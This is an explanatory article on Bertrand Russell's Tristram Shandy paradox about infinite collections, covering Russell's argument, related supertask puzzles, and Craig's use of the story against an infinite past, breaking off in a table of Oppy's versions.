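# Russell's Tristram Shandy Paradox

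## What did Russell claim about Tristram Shandy, and how did he argue for it?

The Tristram Shandy paradox is a puzzle about infinity in which a man writing his autobiography takes a year to describe each day of his life, so the number of days he has lived but not yet described keeps growing. The British philosopher and logician Bertrand Russell published it twice, for general readers in a 1901 essay and in a stricter form in a 1903 book. He argued that if the man lived forever and kept writing, he would eventually describe any given day of his life. Russell used the story to illustrate that an infinite collection can have exactly as many members as a part of itself. Philosophers of religion later reversed the story to argue that the past had a beginning.

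### The passage in Sterne

Tristram Shandy is the narrator of Laurence Sterne's comic novel *The Life and Opinions of Tristram Shandy, Gentleman*, which appeared in nine volumes between 1759 and 1767. He sets out to tell his life from the start but digresses so much that he does not reach his own birth until the third volume. In the thirteenth chapter of the fourth volume, published in 1761, he observes that after a year of writing he is almost in the middle of that volume and has got no further than his first day. He therefore has 364 more days to write up than when he began, and he concludes that "the more I write, the more I shall have to write". He says that writing twelve volumes a year, as someone has proposed, would not alter his prospects, and that he will never overtake himself.

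Shandy's arithmetic is slightly off. He reckons that he will live 364 times faster than he writes, but if he lives 365 days while describing one, he lives 365 times as fast as he writes. 364 is the number of days added each year to his backlog of days not yet written up.

In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) wrote that Tristram Shandy took two years to record the first two days of his life, whereas in the novel he takes one year to record one day. The rate is the same, so the difference does not affect Russell's argument. Russell also wrote that Tristram Shandy "lamented" his situation, which does not match the tone of the chapter, where the narrator foresees "a fine life of it" and wishes the paper manufacturers well. Russell introduced the story with the words "as we know" and gave no reference. Blackwell (2000), in *A Bibliographical Index for The Principles of Mathematics*,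 traced the allusion to Sterne and recorded a copy of the novel in Russell's library, though Russell may not have consulted it.

### Counting without counting: the essay of 1901

Russell first published the paradox in July 1901, in a magazine called *The International Monthly*. By then he had drafted the part of *The Principles of Mathematics* in which it returns. Byrd, in *Part V of The Principles of Mathematics*, reports that the manuscript went to the press in May 1902 and the book was published in May 1903. In the magazine article, which he later reprinted as *Mathematics and the Metaphysicians*, Russell (1901) wanted to tell lay readers what two German mathematicians, Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor, had discovered about the infinite.

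Russell thought everyone had been held back by a maxim that seems too obvious to question, that if one collection is part of another, the part has fewer members than the whole. For example, Englishmen are only some of the Europeans, and there are fewer of them. To see how the maxim could fail, one needs a way to compare collections without counting them, since nobody can finish counting an infinite collection. Russell asked his readers to imagine a country without a census, in which every man has one wife and every woman one husband. They would know that there are as many men as women without knowing how many there are of either.

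A pairing of this kind, in which each member of either collection has exactly one partner in the other, is a one-to-one correspondence. Russell called two collections "similar" when such a pairing exists, and he took similar collections to have the same number of members. The whole numbers and the even numbers give the standard example:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, …

2, 4, 6, 8, 10, …

Each number in the upper row has its double below it, and each even number in the lower row has its half above it, so every number has exactly one partner. There are therefore as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though the even numbers are only a proper part of the whole numbers, meaning a part that leaves out at least one member (here, every odd number). Dedekind and Cantor defined an infinite collection as one that can be put in one-to-one correspondence with a proper part of itself, which a finite collection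 never can. A collection is countably infinite if it can be put in one-to-one correspondence with the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The even numbers are countably infinite, and so are the days of an endless life that had a first day. Some infinite collections are larger, such as the irrational numbers.

Russell observed that Tristram Shandy will describe the hundredth day in the hundredth year and the thousandth day in the thousandth year. He will be more than 36,000 days old when he starts on day 100, but he will still reach it. Every day, however remote, has a year with the same number, and he describes the day in that year. Russell added that this result depends on there being no more days than years in all of time.

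### The argument in seven steps

In the book Russell admitted that a whole and a part with the same number of terms are "shocking to common-sense", and he offered common sense no help: in the face of proofs, he wrote, it "ought to commit suicide in despair". He then laid the argument out formally. In paraphrase it runs:

1. Tristram Shandy writes up one day's events in a year.
2. Neither the days nor the years have a last member.
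3. In the nth year he writes up the nth day.
4. Any day that one cares to name is the nth, for some number n.
5. So he will write about any day that one cares to name.
6. So no part of the biography will remain unwritten.
7. The times of happening and the times of writing stand in a one-to-one correspondence, and the times of happening are part of the times of writing; so a whole and its part have the same number of terms.

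Step 2 depends on Shandy living forever. If he died at seventy, he would have lived about 25,500 days and described only seventy of them, so the days he lived could not be paired one-to-one with the days he described.

In step 3, writing up one day each year does not by itself guarantee that Shandy gets to every day. If he gave his first year to day 1, his second to day 3, his third to day 5, and so on, he would work at the same rate for ever but never write about the even-numbered days. Russell's conclusion therefore depends on Shandy taking the days in order and skipping none. Step 4 also requires a first day to count from, so the argument does not apply directly to a writer who never began.

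Step 6 follows from step 5 by ordinary logic. Since the day in step 5 could have been any day, Shandy misses no day. Russell did not claim that there is a date on which the book is complete.

### Achilles and the tortoise

Russell called his paradox "strictly correlative to the Achilles", the puzzle by the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea in which Achilles gives a tortoise a head start and can then never catch it. In the familiar version, Achilles must first reach the place the tortoise has just left, and by then the tortoise has moved on. Russell replaced this with an argument about numbers of positions. At every moment each runner is at one place, and neither is ever at the same place twice, so each position of the tortoise corresponds to exactly one position of Achilles, and vice versa. The two series of positions therefore have the same number of terms. The argument also assumes that a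 whole has more terms than any proper part of it, so the tortoise's positions cannot be a proper part of Achilles' positions. But if Achilles caught up, they would be, because he started further back and would have covered all the tortoise's ground as well as his own. So he never catches up. In a note added to the essay in 1917, Russell conceded that this was a new argument for Zeno's conclusion and did not show what Zeno had in mind.

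The book illustrates the point with a calculation. As x runs from 0 to 1, Achilles is at 1 + 2x and the tortoise is at 2 + x. Halfway through, Achilles is at 2 and the tortoise is at 2½, and at the end both are at 3. Achilles has passed through every point from 1 to 3, while the tortoise has covered half that distance, from 2 to 3. Yet each value of x pairs one position of Achilles with one position of the tortoise.

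The two puzzles are correlative because their arguments run in opposite directions. The Achilles starts from the assumption that a whole and its part can never be similar, and ends in the absurdity that a faster runner cannot overtake a slower one. The Tristram Shandy starts from what Russell called a platitude and concludes that a whole and its part can be similar. Russell also described the contrast in terms of limits. Achilles and the tortoise start apart and approach a common point, which the axiom about wholes and parts would forbid. Tristram Shandy's living and his writing start together and draw ever further apart, yet cover the same days. In the essay, Russell wrote that the tortoise "will go just as far as Achilles" if it has enough time.

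### The abstract form, and a fault in step 7

Russell then stripped away the diary. Let x be the time since Tristram Shandy's birth, in days, and let f(x) be the moment of his life that he is describing at time x. The function starts at 0 when x is 0 and grows uniformly. Russell left the rate open; at a year to a day it is

f(x) = x/365.

After one year he has reached the end of day 1, and after a hundred years the end of day 100. At every time after the start, f(x) is less than x, so he is always describing something that has already happened. But f(x) still takes every value from 0 upwards. He describes what happened t days after his birth when he is 365t days old, which is t years after his birth.

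Over an endless life, the moments Shandy describes are the same as the moments he lives through. In any stretch from time 0 to x, however, the moments he has described are only a proper part of those he has lived through. Russell pointed out that it is a fallacy to infer from this that the same holds for his whole endless life.

That remark undermines Russell's step 7, which asserts that the times of happening are part of the times of writing. The pairing is surprising only if they are a proper part. But on the abstract version, events happen and Shandy writes at every moment from 0 onwards, so the two classes are the same, and every class is similar to itself, even a finite one such as three apples. Thinking in days and years doesn't solve the problem, because a day is a portion of a year but not a member of the collection of years.

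A cleaner example lies close at hand. Pair each year with its own first day. If one ignores leap years, these first days are days 1, 366, 731 and so on, and they are a proper part of all the days of his life, since day 2 is not among them. Next pair the nth year with the nth day, as in step 3. The two pairings together join every day of his life to one of the first days:

| Day that he describes | Year in which he describes it | Day on which he starts |
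|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 366 |
| 3 | 3 | 731 |
| 100 | 100 | 36,136 |
| n | n | 365(n − 1) + 1 |

So there are as many days in his life as days on which he starts a new entry. This matches the case of the even numbers, except that the gap is 365 instead of 2. Russell had already reached the claim about the biography at step 6, so it doesn't depend on step 7. Only the lesson about wholes and parts needs the repair.

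### Why the axiom had to go

In the next section of the book, Russell concluded that one must reject the Achilles, because arithmetic directly contradicts it, and accept the Tristram Shandy. He argued that the only premise of the Achilles that can be rejected is the axiom that a whole has more terms than its part, and the Tristram Shandy does not use that axiom. The mathematician Philip Jourdain (1918), in his parody *The Philosophy of Mr. B\*rtr\*nd R\*ss\*ll*, suggested that Sterne's narrator had seen all this for himself, because he makes his father come out ahead by a calculation that works only if a whole can equal its part.

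Russell argued that the axiom has no evidence in its favour except its supposed self-evidence, and that it leads to exact contradictions. For example, the pairing implies that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, while the axiom implies that there are fewer. Russell noted that Leibniz had treated this sort of correlation as a contradiction in the infinite. The contradiction depends on both the axiom and the rule that similar collections have the same number, so a defender of the axiom could give up the rule. Russell built the rule into his definition of number, by which the number of a collection is the class of all collections similar to it. A good reason for that choice is that someone who judges size only by what contains what can say that the even numbers are fewer than the whole numbers, but cannot compare days with years, or husbands with wives, because neither collection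 contains the other.

Russell also explained why the axiom had seemed so certain. He said that it is true, and provable, for every finite collection, and that people meet no other kind in engineering, astronomy or accounts, "even those of Rockefeller and the Chancellor of the ...". With a finite collection, one can list the members of the whole and of the part and see that some are left over. An infinite collection cannot be listed in full, so one has only the rule that defines its members. Russell compared extending the axiom to infinite collections to the reasoning of philosophers in Central Africa who had concluded that all men are black.

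## How can every day be written up if he falls ever further behind?

Russell's pairing of days with years does not slow the growth of the backlog. If every year has 365 days, then after n years Tristram Shandy has lived 365n days and described n of them, so 364n remain to be described. The backlog is 3,640 days after ten years and 364,000 after a thousand. At the end of every year, he has described exactly 1/365 of the days he has lived.

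### The backlog grows, but its members change

After n years the backlog consists of days n + 1 to 365n. At the end of the first year it runs from day 2 to day 365, and at the end of the hundredth from day 101 to day 36,500. Day 100 is still in the backlog after 99 years, but Shandy writes it up in the hundredth. In general, he writes up day n in year n, so every day is eventually written up. The same thing happens in a queue that 365 people join for each one the clerk serves. The queue keeps growing, but if the clerk never stops and serves people in order of arrival, everyone reaches the counter, because each person has only finitely many others in front.

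The wait between living a day and starting to write about it also grows. Year n, when he writes up day n, starts 364(n − 1) days after that day does. The wait is 364 days for day 2, 36,036 days (nearly 99 years) for day 100, and 363,636 days (a little over 996 years) for day 1,000. The waits have no upper limit, but each is finite, so on this schedule every day is eventually written up.

Two statements are easy to confuse here:

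- For every day, there is a year in which he writes it up.
- There is a year by which he has written up every day.

It is true that for every day there is a year by the end of which he has written it up, since he writes up day n in year n. It is false that there is a year by the end of which he has written up every day. By the end of the millionth year, for example, he has not reached day 1,000,001. The two statements differ in the order of "every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. In the first, the year can depend on the day, while in the second, one year has to work for all the days. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

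It is a similar mistake to infer that someone who is always behind must miss something. At the end of every year, some day has not yet been written up. It does not follow that one particular day is still unwritten at the end of every year, and on Russell's schedule no day is.

### Same numbers, different outcome

Shandy can keep up Russell's rate and still miss days, as he does if he skips the even-numbered ones, and the size of the backlog does not settle the matter either. Suppose that in each year he writes up only that year's first day. He still produces one entry a year and still has 364n days waiting after n years:

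| End of year | Days lived | Days written up | Backlog | That year's entry, taking days in order | That year's entry, first days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 1 | 364 | day 1 | day 1 |
| 10 | 3,650 | 10 | 3,640 | day 10 | day 3,286 |
| 100 | 36,500 | 100 | 36,400 | day 100 | day 36,136 |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 1,000 | 364,000 | day 1,000 | day 364,636 |

The first four columns do not show which schedule he is following. If he writes up only the first day of each year, he never describes the other 364, even though he is always writing about the current year. If he takes the days in order, he writes about an ever more distant past but eventually describes each one.

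He could also leave exactly one week unwritten. If he writes up day 1 in the first year, day 9 in the second, day 10 in the third and so on, he skips days 2 to 8 and gets to all the rest. The yearly totals are again the same.

Russell's method of counting by one-to-one correspondence does not distinguish the schedules either. On each schedule, the days Shandy lives and the days he writes up over his whole life can both be paired with the whole numbers, so there are as many days written up as days lived, even when infinitely many days are missing from the book. Whether every day is written up depends on which day he assigns to each year. The philosopher Graham Oppy allowed for this when he retold the story. In *The Tristram Shandy Paradox* (Oppy, 2002), he states that no part of the diary remains forever unwritten, but adds the qualification in brackets that at any rate no part need remain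 so.

### Does he finish?

Some writers have put Russell's conclusion more strongly, including Clark (2012), who wrote in *Paradoxes from A to Z* that Shandy can continue his autobiography at the same rate and "still finish it if he never dies". Like Russell, Clark gave Shandy two years for his first two days, so he paired each two-day period of the life with a two-year period of writing. Shandy writes about days 101 and 102 in years 101 and 102, about a century late, and about days 1001 and 1002 nearly a millennium late. Pairing single days with single years gives the same dates.

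Clark added that Shandy would have to remember further and further back, without limit. No fixed span of memory would be enough, because the wait between living a day and writing about it keeps growing. Russell assumes in his argument that Shandy can remember or look up what he needs.

Clark advised readers to start with his entry on Galileo's paradox, in which the whole numbers pair off with their squares just as they do with the even numbers. He also mentioned Russell's analogy with the Achilles, and he called the Tristram Shandy "essentially similar" to Hilbert's Hotel, the German mathematician David Hilbert's story of a full hotel with infinitely many rooms. The receptionist finds room for a new guest by moving the guest in room 1 to room 2, the guest in room 2 to room 3, and so on. Both cases pair an infinite collection with a proper part of itself. But the hotel's guests could all move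 at the same moment, leaving a room for the newcomer, whereas Shandy writes his entries one after another, taking a year over each, and never reaches a time when all of them are written.

Adolf Fraenkel, a German-born mathematician, was more guarded in the 1928 edition of his introduction to set theory. In the translation given by PlanetMath's *The Paradox of Tristram Shandy*, he said that the biography would of course never be ready if Shandy continued in this manner. He then said that it would be "ready" (the quotation marks are his) if Shandy lived for a countable infinity of years, because every day, however late, would eventually be described.

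The philosopher David Oderberg objected to saying that Shandy finishes. As Oppy reports the objection, Shandy finishes only if at some point he stops writing with no earlier part of his life unreported, and in Russell's story he never does. Oppy agreed, but replied that this was the point of the story, because Shandy leaves no day out by writing for ever. At this stage Oppy thought that Russell had either used the word "finishes" carelessly or expected too much of his readers.

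Oppy later changed his mind. In *The Tristram Shandy Paradox: Reply to Oderberg*, he quoted Russell's passage in full and pointed out that Russell claims only that no part of the biography would have remained unwritten. He concluded that Russell had been neither careless nor confused, and traced the confusion to the American philosopher William Lane Craig, who in 1979 attributed to Russell the view that an immortal Shandy could complete the entire book.

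The story would be inconsistent if Shandy ever stopped writing with every day up to then described. He can describe a day only after living it, and describing it takes him a year, so he can't have described the day on which he stops. This would be true even if he had lived for only a week, so the inconsistency has nothing to do with infinity. Oderberg is therefore right that Russell's Shandy never finishes, but this is no objection to what Russell said.

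Oppy went a little too far in the other direction. He took Shandy's real complaint to be that work piles up faster than he can deal with it, and said that immortality relieves this complaint. Immortality removes the need to leave some of the work undone, but the work still piles up just as fast.

### The whole autobiography in an hour

Achilles, unlike Shandy, finishes his task. If he runs half a mile, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, he has infinitely many stretches to cover, but each takes less time than the one before. Clark explains how such a series can have a finite sum. The running totals 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … come as close to 1 as one likes without passing it, and mathematicians define the sum as this limit.

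A supertask is an infinite sequence of separate acts carried out within a finite time. The term comes from a 1954 paper by the British philosopher J. F. Thomson. Shandy's project is not a supertask, because each entry takes a year and infinitely many years do not fit into a finite time. Thomson warned against confusing the two cases. In a passage quoted in *Hypercomputation, Frege, Deleuze* (2015), he observed that a lump of chocolate may be divisible into any number of parts one chooses without being divisible into infinitely many parts. In a later reply to a critic, he wrote that when a sequence of times has no upper bound, the task does not even appear possible to complete.

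Turning Shandy's project into a supertask requires speeding up both his life and his writing. If his first year lasts half an hour, his second a quarter of an hour, and his nth 1/2ⁿ of an hour, all the years together last one hour. Each day of the first year then lasts about five seconds. He still lives 365 days each year and writes up one day, taking the days in order.

Shandy has written up every day by the end of the hour, even though his position seems to get hopeless as time runs out. After ten years he has 3,640 days waiting and about three and a half seconds left, and after twenty years he has 7,280 days waiting and about three and a half thousandths of a second left. The backlog passes any given finite number before the hour ends. But every day has a number n, and Shandy finishes describing day n when 1/2ⁿ of an hour still remains.

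There is now a time by which he has written up every day, although it does not fall within any of his years, and there is still no last page. Max Black, writing in 1950, and later Jeremy Gwiazda argued that a task without a final step cannot be completed, even by Achilles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) sets out the usual reply, that "complete" can mean either performing a final action or carrying out every step. The two meanings are equivalent for a finite task, but an infinite task can be complete in the second sense only, as Shandy's is at the end of his hour. This reply seems right, but it would not help the Shandy who takes a year to write up each day, because he never reaches a time by which he has carried out every step.

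The argument about the hour assumes that what Shandy has written stays written. The timetable does not guarantee this, because it covers only moments before the end of the hour. All the ink could vanish exactly when the hour ends without contradicting the timetable. Paul Benacerraf, an American philosopher, made the corresponding point in 1962 about a lamp that Thomson had imagined. Someone switches the lamp on and off infinitely often, at ever shorter intervals, within two minutes. Thomson argued that at two minutes it could be neither on nor off, since each time it is switched on it is then switched off, and vice versa. Benacerraf replied that this pattern holds only before the two minutes are up, and that the description leaves the lamp's state at two minutes open.

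John Earman and John Norton later described a mechanism that would determine the lamp's final state. A metal ball bounces on a plate, lower each time, and comes to rest after infinitely many bounces. The lamp ends up on if contact with the plate closes the circuit, and off if contact breaks it.

Shandy's pages are easier to deal with than the lamp. The lamp keeps switching on and off until the two minutes are up, so we can't work out its final state by assuming that it stays as it was. The page for day 100 is blank until the hundredth year, and from the end of that year it is full at every later moment of the hour. It could be blank at the end of the hour only if something wiped it at that instant.

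### A jar of numbered balls

Sped up in this way, the story has the same structure as a puzzle that the mathematician John Littlewood published in 1953 and Sheldon Ross later expanded in a probability textbook. Someone drops balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then drops in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on at ever-increasing speed, until the whole infinite supply has gone in. The jar holds 9 balls after the first stage and 9n after the nth. Littlewood and Ross both answered that the jar is empty at the end, because ball n came out at the nth stage. In Shandy's case, 365 days go in at each stage and one comes out, so 364n days remain after the nth stage.

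The natural objection is that the totals 9, 18, 27, … grow without limit, so the jar should end up with infinitely many balls. Victor Allis and Teunis Koetsier defended the answer "none" in 1991 with a principle of continuity. They argued that a ball's position changes continuously, so a ball that has been outside the jar since the nth stage cannot jump back in at the last instant. Jean Paul Van Bendegem challenged the principle, and Allis and Koetsier answered him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Earman and Norton accepted the continuity of each ball's path but pointed out that the number of balls then grows past every limit and drops at once to zero. The paths and the total therefore cannot both be continuous.

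If Shandy's endless writing were compressed into an hour, we could assume that written pages stay written or that the backlog does not suddenly vanish at the end, but not both. It is better to assume that the pages stay written. The size of the backlog depends entirely on which days are still unwritten, so it could not keep growing after every day had been written up. If the backlog were infinite at the end of the hour, some particular days would have to be missing, and nobody could name one.

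The PlanetMath entry draws a more drastic conclusion. In its version, someone repeatedly puts two marbles into an urn and then takes out the lowest-numbered marble in it. The entry argues that set theory cannot be the basis of mathematics, because set theory gives an empty urn while the ordinary mathematics of limits gives infinitely many marbles. This view is eccentric, and the argument for it is weak. The two answers conflict only if the number of marbles at the end has to equal the limit of the numbers along the way, and neither set theory nor the theory of limits requires that.

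The contributor also complained that taking out the highest-numbered marble each time would leave infinitely many behind, even though the procedure is supposedly the same apart from the numbering. But the two procedures remove different marbles. Taking out the lowest number corresponds to Shandy writing up his days in order. Taking out the highest leaves marble 1 and the other odd numbers in the urn for good, much as the Shandy who writes up only first days leaves most of his life out of the book.

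If Shandy chose at random which day to write up, he would still get to every day with probability 1, although the entry treats the outcome of a random choice as a question without an answer. Suppose that from his second year he picks each day at random from those not yet written up. After m years there are 364m of them, so the chance that he passes over a particular one in the next year is 1 − 1/(364m). The chance that he passes it over for ever is the product of these factors for all the years to come, which is zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A day from his first year that he has not yet described has an even chance of being written up only after about 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ years.

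Jeffrey Barrett and Frank Arntzenius used the same structure to build a puzzle about rational choice. A player starts with nothing and gets an endless series of offers. Each time, the player can take one dollar, or take a larger batch of numbered dollar bills and hand back the bill with the lowest number. The second option nets three dollars at the first offer and seven at the second, and is better every time. But a player who always chooses it, and gets through all the offers in a finite time, hands back every bill and ends with nothing.

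Some philosophers take results like these as evidence that supertasks are impossible. Schmid (2021), in *A Step-by-Step Argument for Causal Finitism*, constructs new variants of the numbered balls and of Thomson's lamp that conflict with principles he finds plausible. He argues that the best solution is causal finitism, the view that nothing can have an infinite causal history. Clark raises the milder doubt that our notion of a task may not allow tasks to be arbitrarily short. He notes that we can avoid this problem for Achilles by speaking of the intervals he crosses instead of tasks he performs. We can't do the same for Shandy, because writing an entry is plainly a task, and to write the same amount in ever less time, his pen would have to move ever faster.

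These doubts count against the autobiography written in an hour. If causal finitism is true, infinitely many acts of writing could never produce a finished book. The objection does not apply to Russell's own version, in which Shandy takes a year to write up each day, because at any time he has written only finitely many entries.

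## If he had always been writing, should he have finished by now?

Russell's Tristram Shandy starts writing on a particular day and never stops. In 1979 William Lane Craig imagined a Shandy who has been writing throughout an infinite past. Craig wanted to show that the past could not be infinite, as a step in his argument that the universe has a cause, which he takes to be God.

### The kalam cosmological argument

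Craig named the argument after kalam, the tradition of Islamic theology from which he took it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument* describes a version by al-Ghazali (1058–1111) and says that it entered medieval Christian thought through Bonaventure. Morriston (1999), in *Must the Past Have a Beginning?*, gives Craig's version:

1. Anything that comes into existence has a cause.
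2. The universe had a beginning.
3. So something caused the universe.

Craig defends the second step partly with scientific evidence and partly with two philosophical arguments. One is that an actual infinite, a collection that contains infinitely many members, cannot exist in reality. The other would apply even if some actual infinites could exist:

1. A collection formed by successive addition cannot be actually infinite.
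2. The series of past events is a collection formed by successive addition.
3. Therefore the series of past events cannot be actually infinite.

Successive addition means adding one member after another, as each new day adds to the past. Craig supports the first premise by saying that one can always add one more before arriving at infinity. Morriston objects that this is clearly true only of someone who starts with a first member, and doesn't rule out someone who has always been adding members. Craig thinks that explaining an infinite series of events by an infinite series of hours begs the question, since the hours must also have passed one by one. Morriston answers that a critic doesn't have to prove that an infinite past is possible, and only has to show that Craig hasn't proved it impossible.

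Some writers thought that an infinite past would have to include a day infinitely long ago, from which nobody could ever have reached today. Smith (1987), in *Infinity and the Past*, found this assumption in the work of Craig, G. J. Whitrow and Pamela Huby, and argued that it is false. If today is day 0, the days before it can be numbered

…, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0.

There are infinitely many negative whole numbers, because each has another before it. But only finitely many lie between any one of them and 0. An infinite past can therefore consist entirely of days that are each a finite number of days before today.

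Smith also considered an objection suggested by William Vallicella. The negative whole numbers can be listed with the even ones first, as …, −6, −4, −2, …, −5, −3, −1, and in this list infinitely many numbers separate −4 from −3. Smith replied that the distance between two members depends on the order of the list. Listing past days in a new order does not change when they happened. Bellotti (2023), in *Some arguments against the possibility of an infinite past*, notes that Thomas Aquinas had already made the main point in the thirteenth century, when he argued against Bonaventure that any past day is only finitely many days ago, even if the world has always existed.

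### Craig's argument from correspondence

Craig supposed that Shandy had been writing from eternity, taking a year to write up each day, and asked, "Would he now be penning his final page?" The days and years of an infinite past can be paired one to one. Craig inferred that Shandy has had enough years to describe every day, so the book should be complete. But Shandy can't yet have written up today. Craig concluded that an infinite past is absurd, and that what he called the Principle of Correspondence, the rule that collections have the same number of members if they can be paired off, fails in the real world. In a separate argument, he asked why Shandy had not finished yesterday.

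David Oderberg, who defends Craig, denied that the days and years could be paired without a fixed starting point. In *The Tristram Shandy Paradox*, Oppy replied that one can count back from the end, pairing the last day with the last year, the second-last day with the second-last year, and so on. This shows that there are as many days as years, but an autobiographer could not write in this order, because the second-last year ended 365 days ago, when the second-last day was still 363 days in the future. Two collections with the same number of members can always be paired in some way, but this does not guarantee a pairing in which each day comes before the year in which he describes it.

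No other pairing of days with years of writing would complete the book either. He needs a year to record each day, and a year has not passed since yesterday. So, as in the forward story, the most recent days must be missing however long he has been writing. Morriston points out that even a Shandy who needed only one day to describe each day could not have recorded today.

The philosopher Robin Small had answered Craig along these lines in 1986. In a passage quoted in *The Tristram Shandy Paradox: Reply to Oderberg*, Small says that even if Shandy has been writing from eternity, we need not infer that he has written his last page, and that "we cannot make both assertions". Oppy compares the story of the finished book to an inconsistent story about a taxi ride, which would not show that taxi rides are impossible. According to Morriston, Craig later accepted that his critics seemed to be right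 so far, and turned to a different argument.

### Why the schedule cannot reach back for ever

Even if the book need not be complete, Shandy cannot always have been writing up past days, in order and without skipping any, and still be writing now.

If every past day is finitely distant, the day he is describing now was a finite number of days ago, say 1,000,000. A year ago he was describing the day before that one, and k years ago he was describing a day 1,000,000 + k days before today. But k years ago is 365k days before today. With each year we go back, the date of writing moves back 365 days and the day he describes moves back only one, so the gap between them shrinks by 364 days.

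| Years ago (k) | Date of writing, in days before today | Day he describes, in days before today | Position of that day when he writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 days in the past |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 1,001,000 | 636,000 days in the past |
| 2,000 | 730,000 | 1,002,000 | 272,000 days in the past |
| 2,747 | 1,002,655 | 1,002,747 | 92 days in the past |
| 2,748 | 1,003,020 | 1,002,748 | 272 days in the future |
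| 3,000 | 1,095,000 | 1,003,000 | 92,000 days in the future |

Until 2,748 years ago, he was describing days that had not yet happened. A larger gap only moves the problem further back. If he is now describing a day a billion days ago, the gap disappears a little under 2.75 million years ago. The size of the gap therefore limits how long he can have kept to this schedule. In Russell's forward story, the gap also shrinks as we go back, but it reaches zero on the day he began writing.

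It does not follow that the past is finite. Morriston sets out three claims that he takes to conflict: the past could be infinite; if it were, Shandy could always have been writing his autobiography, taking a year to cover each day; and Shandy cannot write about future days. Craig gives up the first claim, but one can give up the second instead. An infinite past would contain infinitely many years, but it would not make every timetable possible. Oppy compares a race in which a hare has increased its lead over a tortoise by 100 metres a minute for 100 minutes and is now 900 metres ahead. The hare must have started 9,100 metres behind, so it had no lead to increase at first. The description is inconsistent, but that does not show that a race can't last 100 minutes.

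The proof assumes that no past day is infinitely distant. In *The Traversal of the Infinite*, Viglione drops this assumption. He adds a remote stretch of days infinitely far before the recent ones. Shandy now describes a day in that stretch, last year he described the day before it, and so on. The gap between the day he writes and the day he describes is then infinite, so although it shrinks by 364 days for each year we go back, it never runs out.

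This Shandy has still not always been writing. During the recent years he describes every day of the remote stretch up to the one he has now reached, which leaves no earlier days for him to have described during the remote stretch itself. He could always have been writing if there were another stretch before that one, another before that, and so on without a first. But such a past contains far more than the infinite series of days, each a finite distance from today, that Craig set out to refute.

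### Infinitely many entries, and days still missing

A Shandy who skips days can have been writing for ever even if every past day is finitely distant. Suppose that each year he writes up the first day of the year before. The day he describes is always about a year in the past, so he never has to describe a day that has not yet happened. He has written one entry for each past year, and there are as many past years as past days. The book therefore has as many entries as there are past days, even though it leaves out 364 days of every year.

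Craig's argument depended on inferring that a book with as many entries as there are past days must be complete. Smith identified this inference and rejected it. He argued that the days written up are only some of the past days but can still be as numerous as all of them, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. He concluded that the book is never complete and that the story is consistent. Bellotti would use the multiples of 365 instead of the even numbers, which better fits one entry a year but makes the same logical point.

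Ellery Eells found a mistake in the rest of Smith's analysis. In *Quentin Smith on Infinity and the Past* (1988), Eells praised Smith for exposing "fatal flaws" in several arguments against an infinite past, but called his treatment of Shandy "off the mark". As Oppy explains in his reply to Oderberg, if Shandy has been writing from eternity and takes the days in order, he must at some time have been writing about the future. Smith had said that the wait between a day and its entry grows as time passes. But if the wait grows every year, it was shorter in each earlier year, and a finite number of days cannot keep shrinking forever as we go back. Smith later accepted the correction, but his point about size still holds because the wait stays the same in the sparse record.

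Oppy blamed the inconsistency on the assumption that Shandy writes about the days in order, and suggested that Shandy could have been writing for ever if he had followed another plan. But the schedule fails because Shandy takes the days in order and also skips none. The sparse record is in chronological order too, and it is consistent because it skips days.

If he also has an endless future, he could eventually write about every day. Suppose he has kept the sparse record up to now. From now on, he alternates between the days he missed, working backwards from the most recent, and new days in order, spending a year on each.

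Bellotti goes further and doubts that the lack of a beginning makes any difference, arguing that Shandy will describe any given past day sooner or later. But that depends on his schedule, because if he kept to the sparse record for ever, he would never describe the second day of any year. Russell's argument does not help here, because it requires a first day to count from.

If Shandy writes only about days that have already come, infinitely many past days are unwritten at any time, whatever order he chooses. He can have written about at most ten of the last 3,650 days, because he must have written those entries in the last ten years. He can have written about at most a thousand of the last 365,000. The number of unwritten days grows without limit as we look further back.

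### Planning ahead

Small also proposed a story in which the pairing of days with years, counted back from the end, does work as a timetable. Shandy has always been writing, but he plans future days instead of recording past ones, and each day takes him a year to plan. He plans his last day in his last year, his second-last day in his second-last year, and his kth-last day in his kth-last year. By the end of his last day, he has planned every day of his life.

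This is the true mirror image of Russell's story. Reversing time turns a first day with an endless future into a last day with a beginningless past, and writing about past days into planning future ones. After n years, Russell's Shandy has a backlog of 364n days. When n years remain in the reversed story, 364n days have been planned but not yet lived. Russell's Shandy starts day 100's entry 36,036 days after that day begins, and the planner finishes the plan for the 100th-last day 36,036 days before that day ends. Craig reversed only half of the story, because he removed the beginning but still had Shandy write about past days.

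The planner completes the plan for his last day only as that day ends. This also matches Russell's story, in which Shandy starts writing about his first day as it begins. Oppy adds that if Russell's Shandy had lived for a while before he started to write, his mirror image would stop planning some time before his last day.

Eells proposed a similar story in which Shandy records future days instead of planning them. Craig objected that Shandy could not record days of which he knows nothing. Morriston found this surprising, since Craig believes that God knows the whole future, and God could tell Shandy what to write. The lecture notes *Kalaam Argument, I* suggest that Shandy might make things up and happen to be right. Small's version avoids Craig's objection, because Shandy can plan a day without knowing what will happen.

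The same notes show that such a book would always have been up to date. Suppose it now covers the whole past and Shandy writes about the days in order. The entry he wrote over the past year must then be about the last day of that year or a later day. The entry he wrote the year before was about the preceding day, which was then still in the future. By the same reasoning, at the end of every earlier year he had already written about everything that had happened by then.

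### Oppy's five versions

Several of these disputes arose because people used the name "Tristram Shandy paradox" for different stories. Oppy distinguished five:

| Version | When he writes | What he writes | Does he stop with every day covered? | Is the timetable possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Russell's forward story | From a first day, for ever | A record of past days | No, he never stops | Yes, if the future can be endless |
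| 2. Forward story with a finished book | From a first day | A record of past days | Yes | No |
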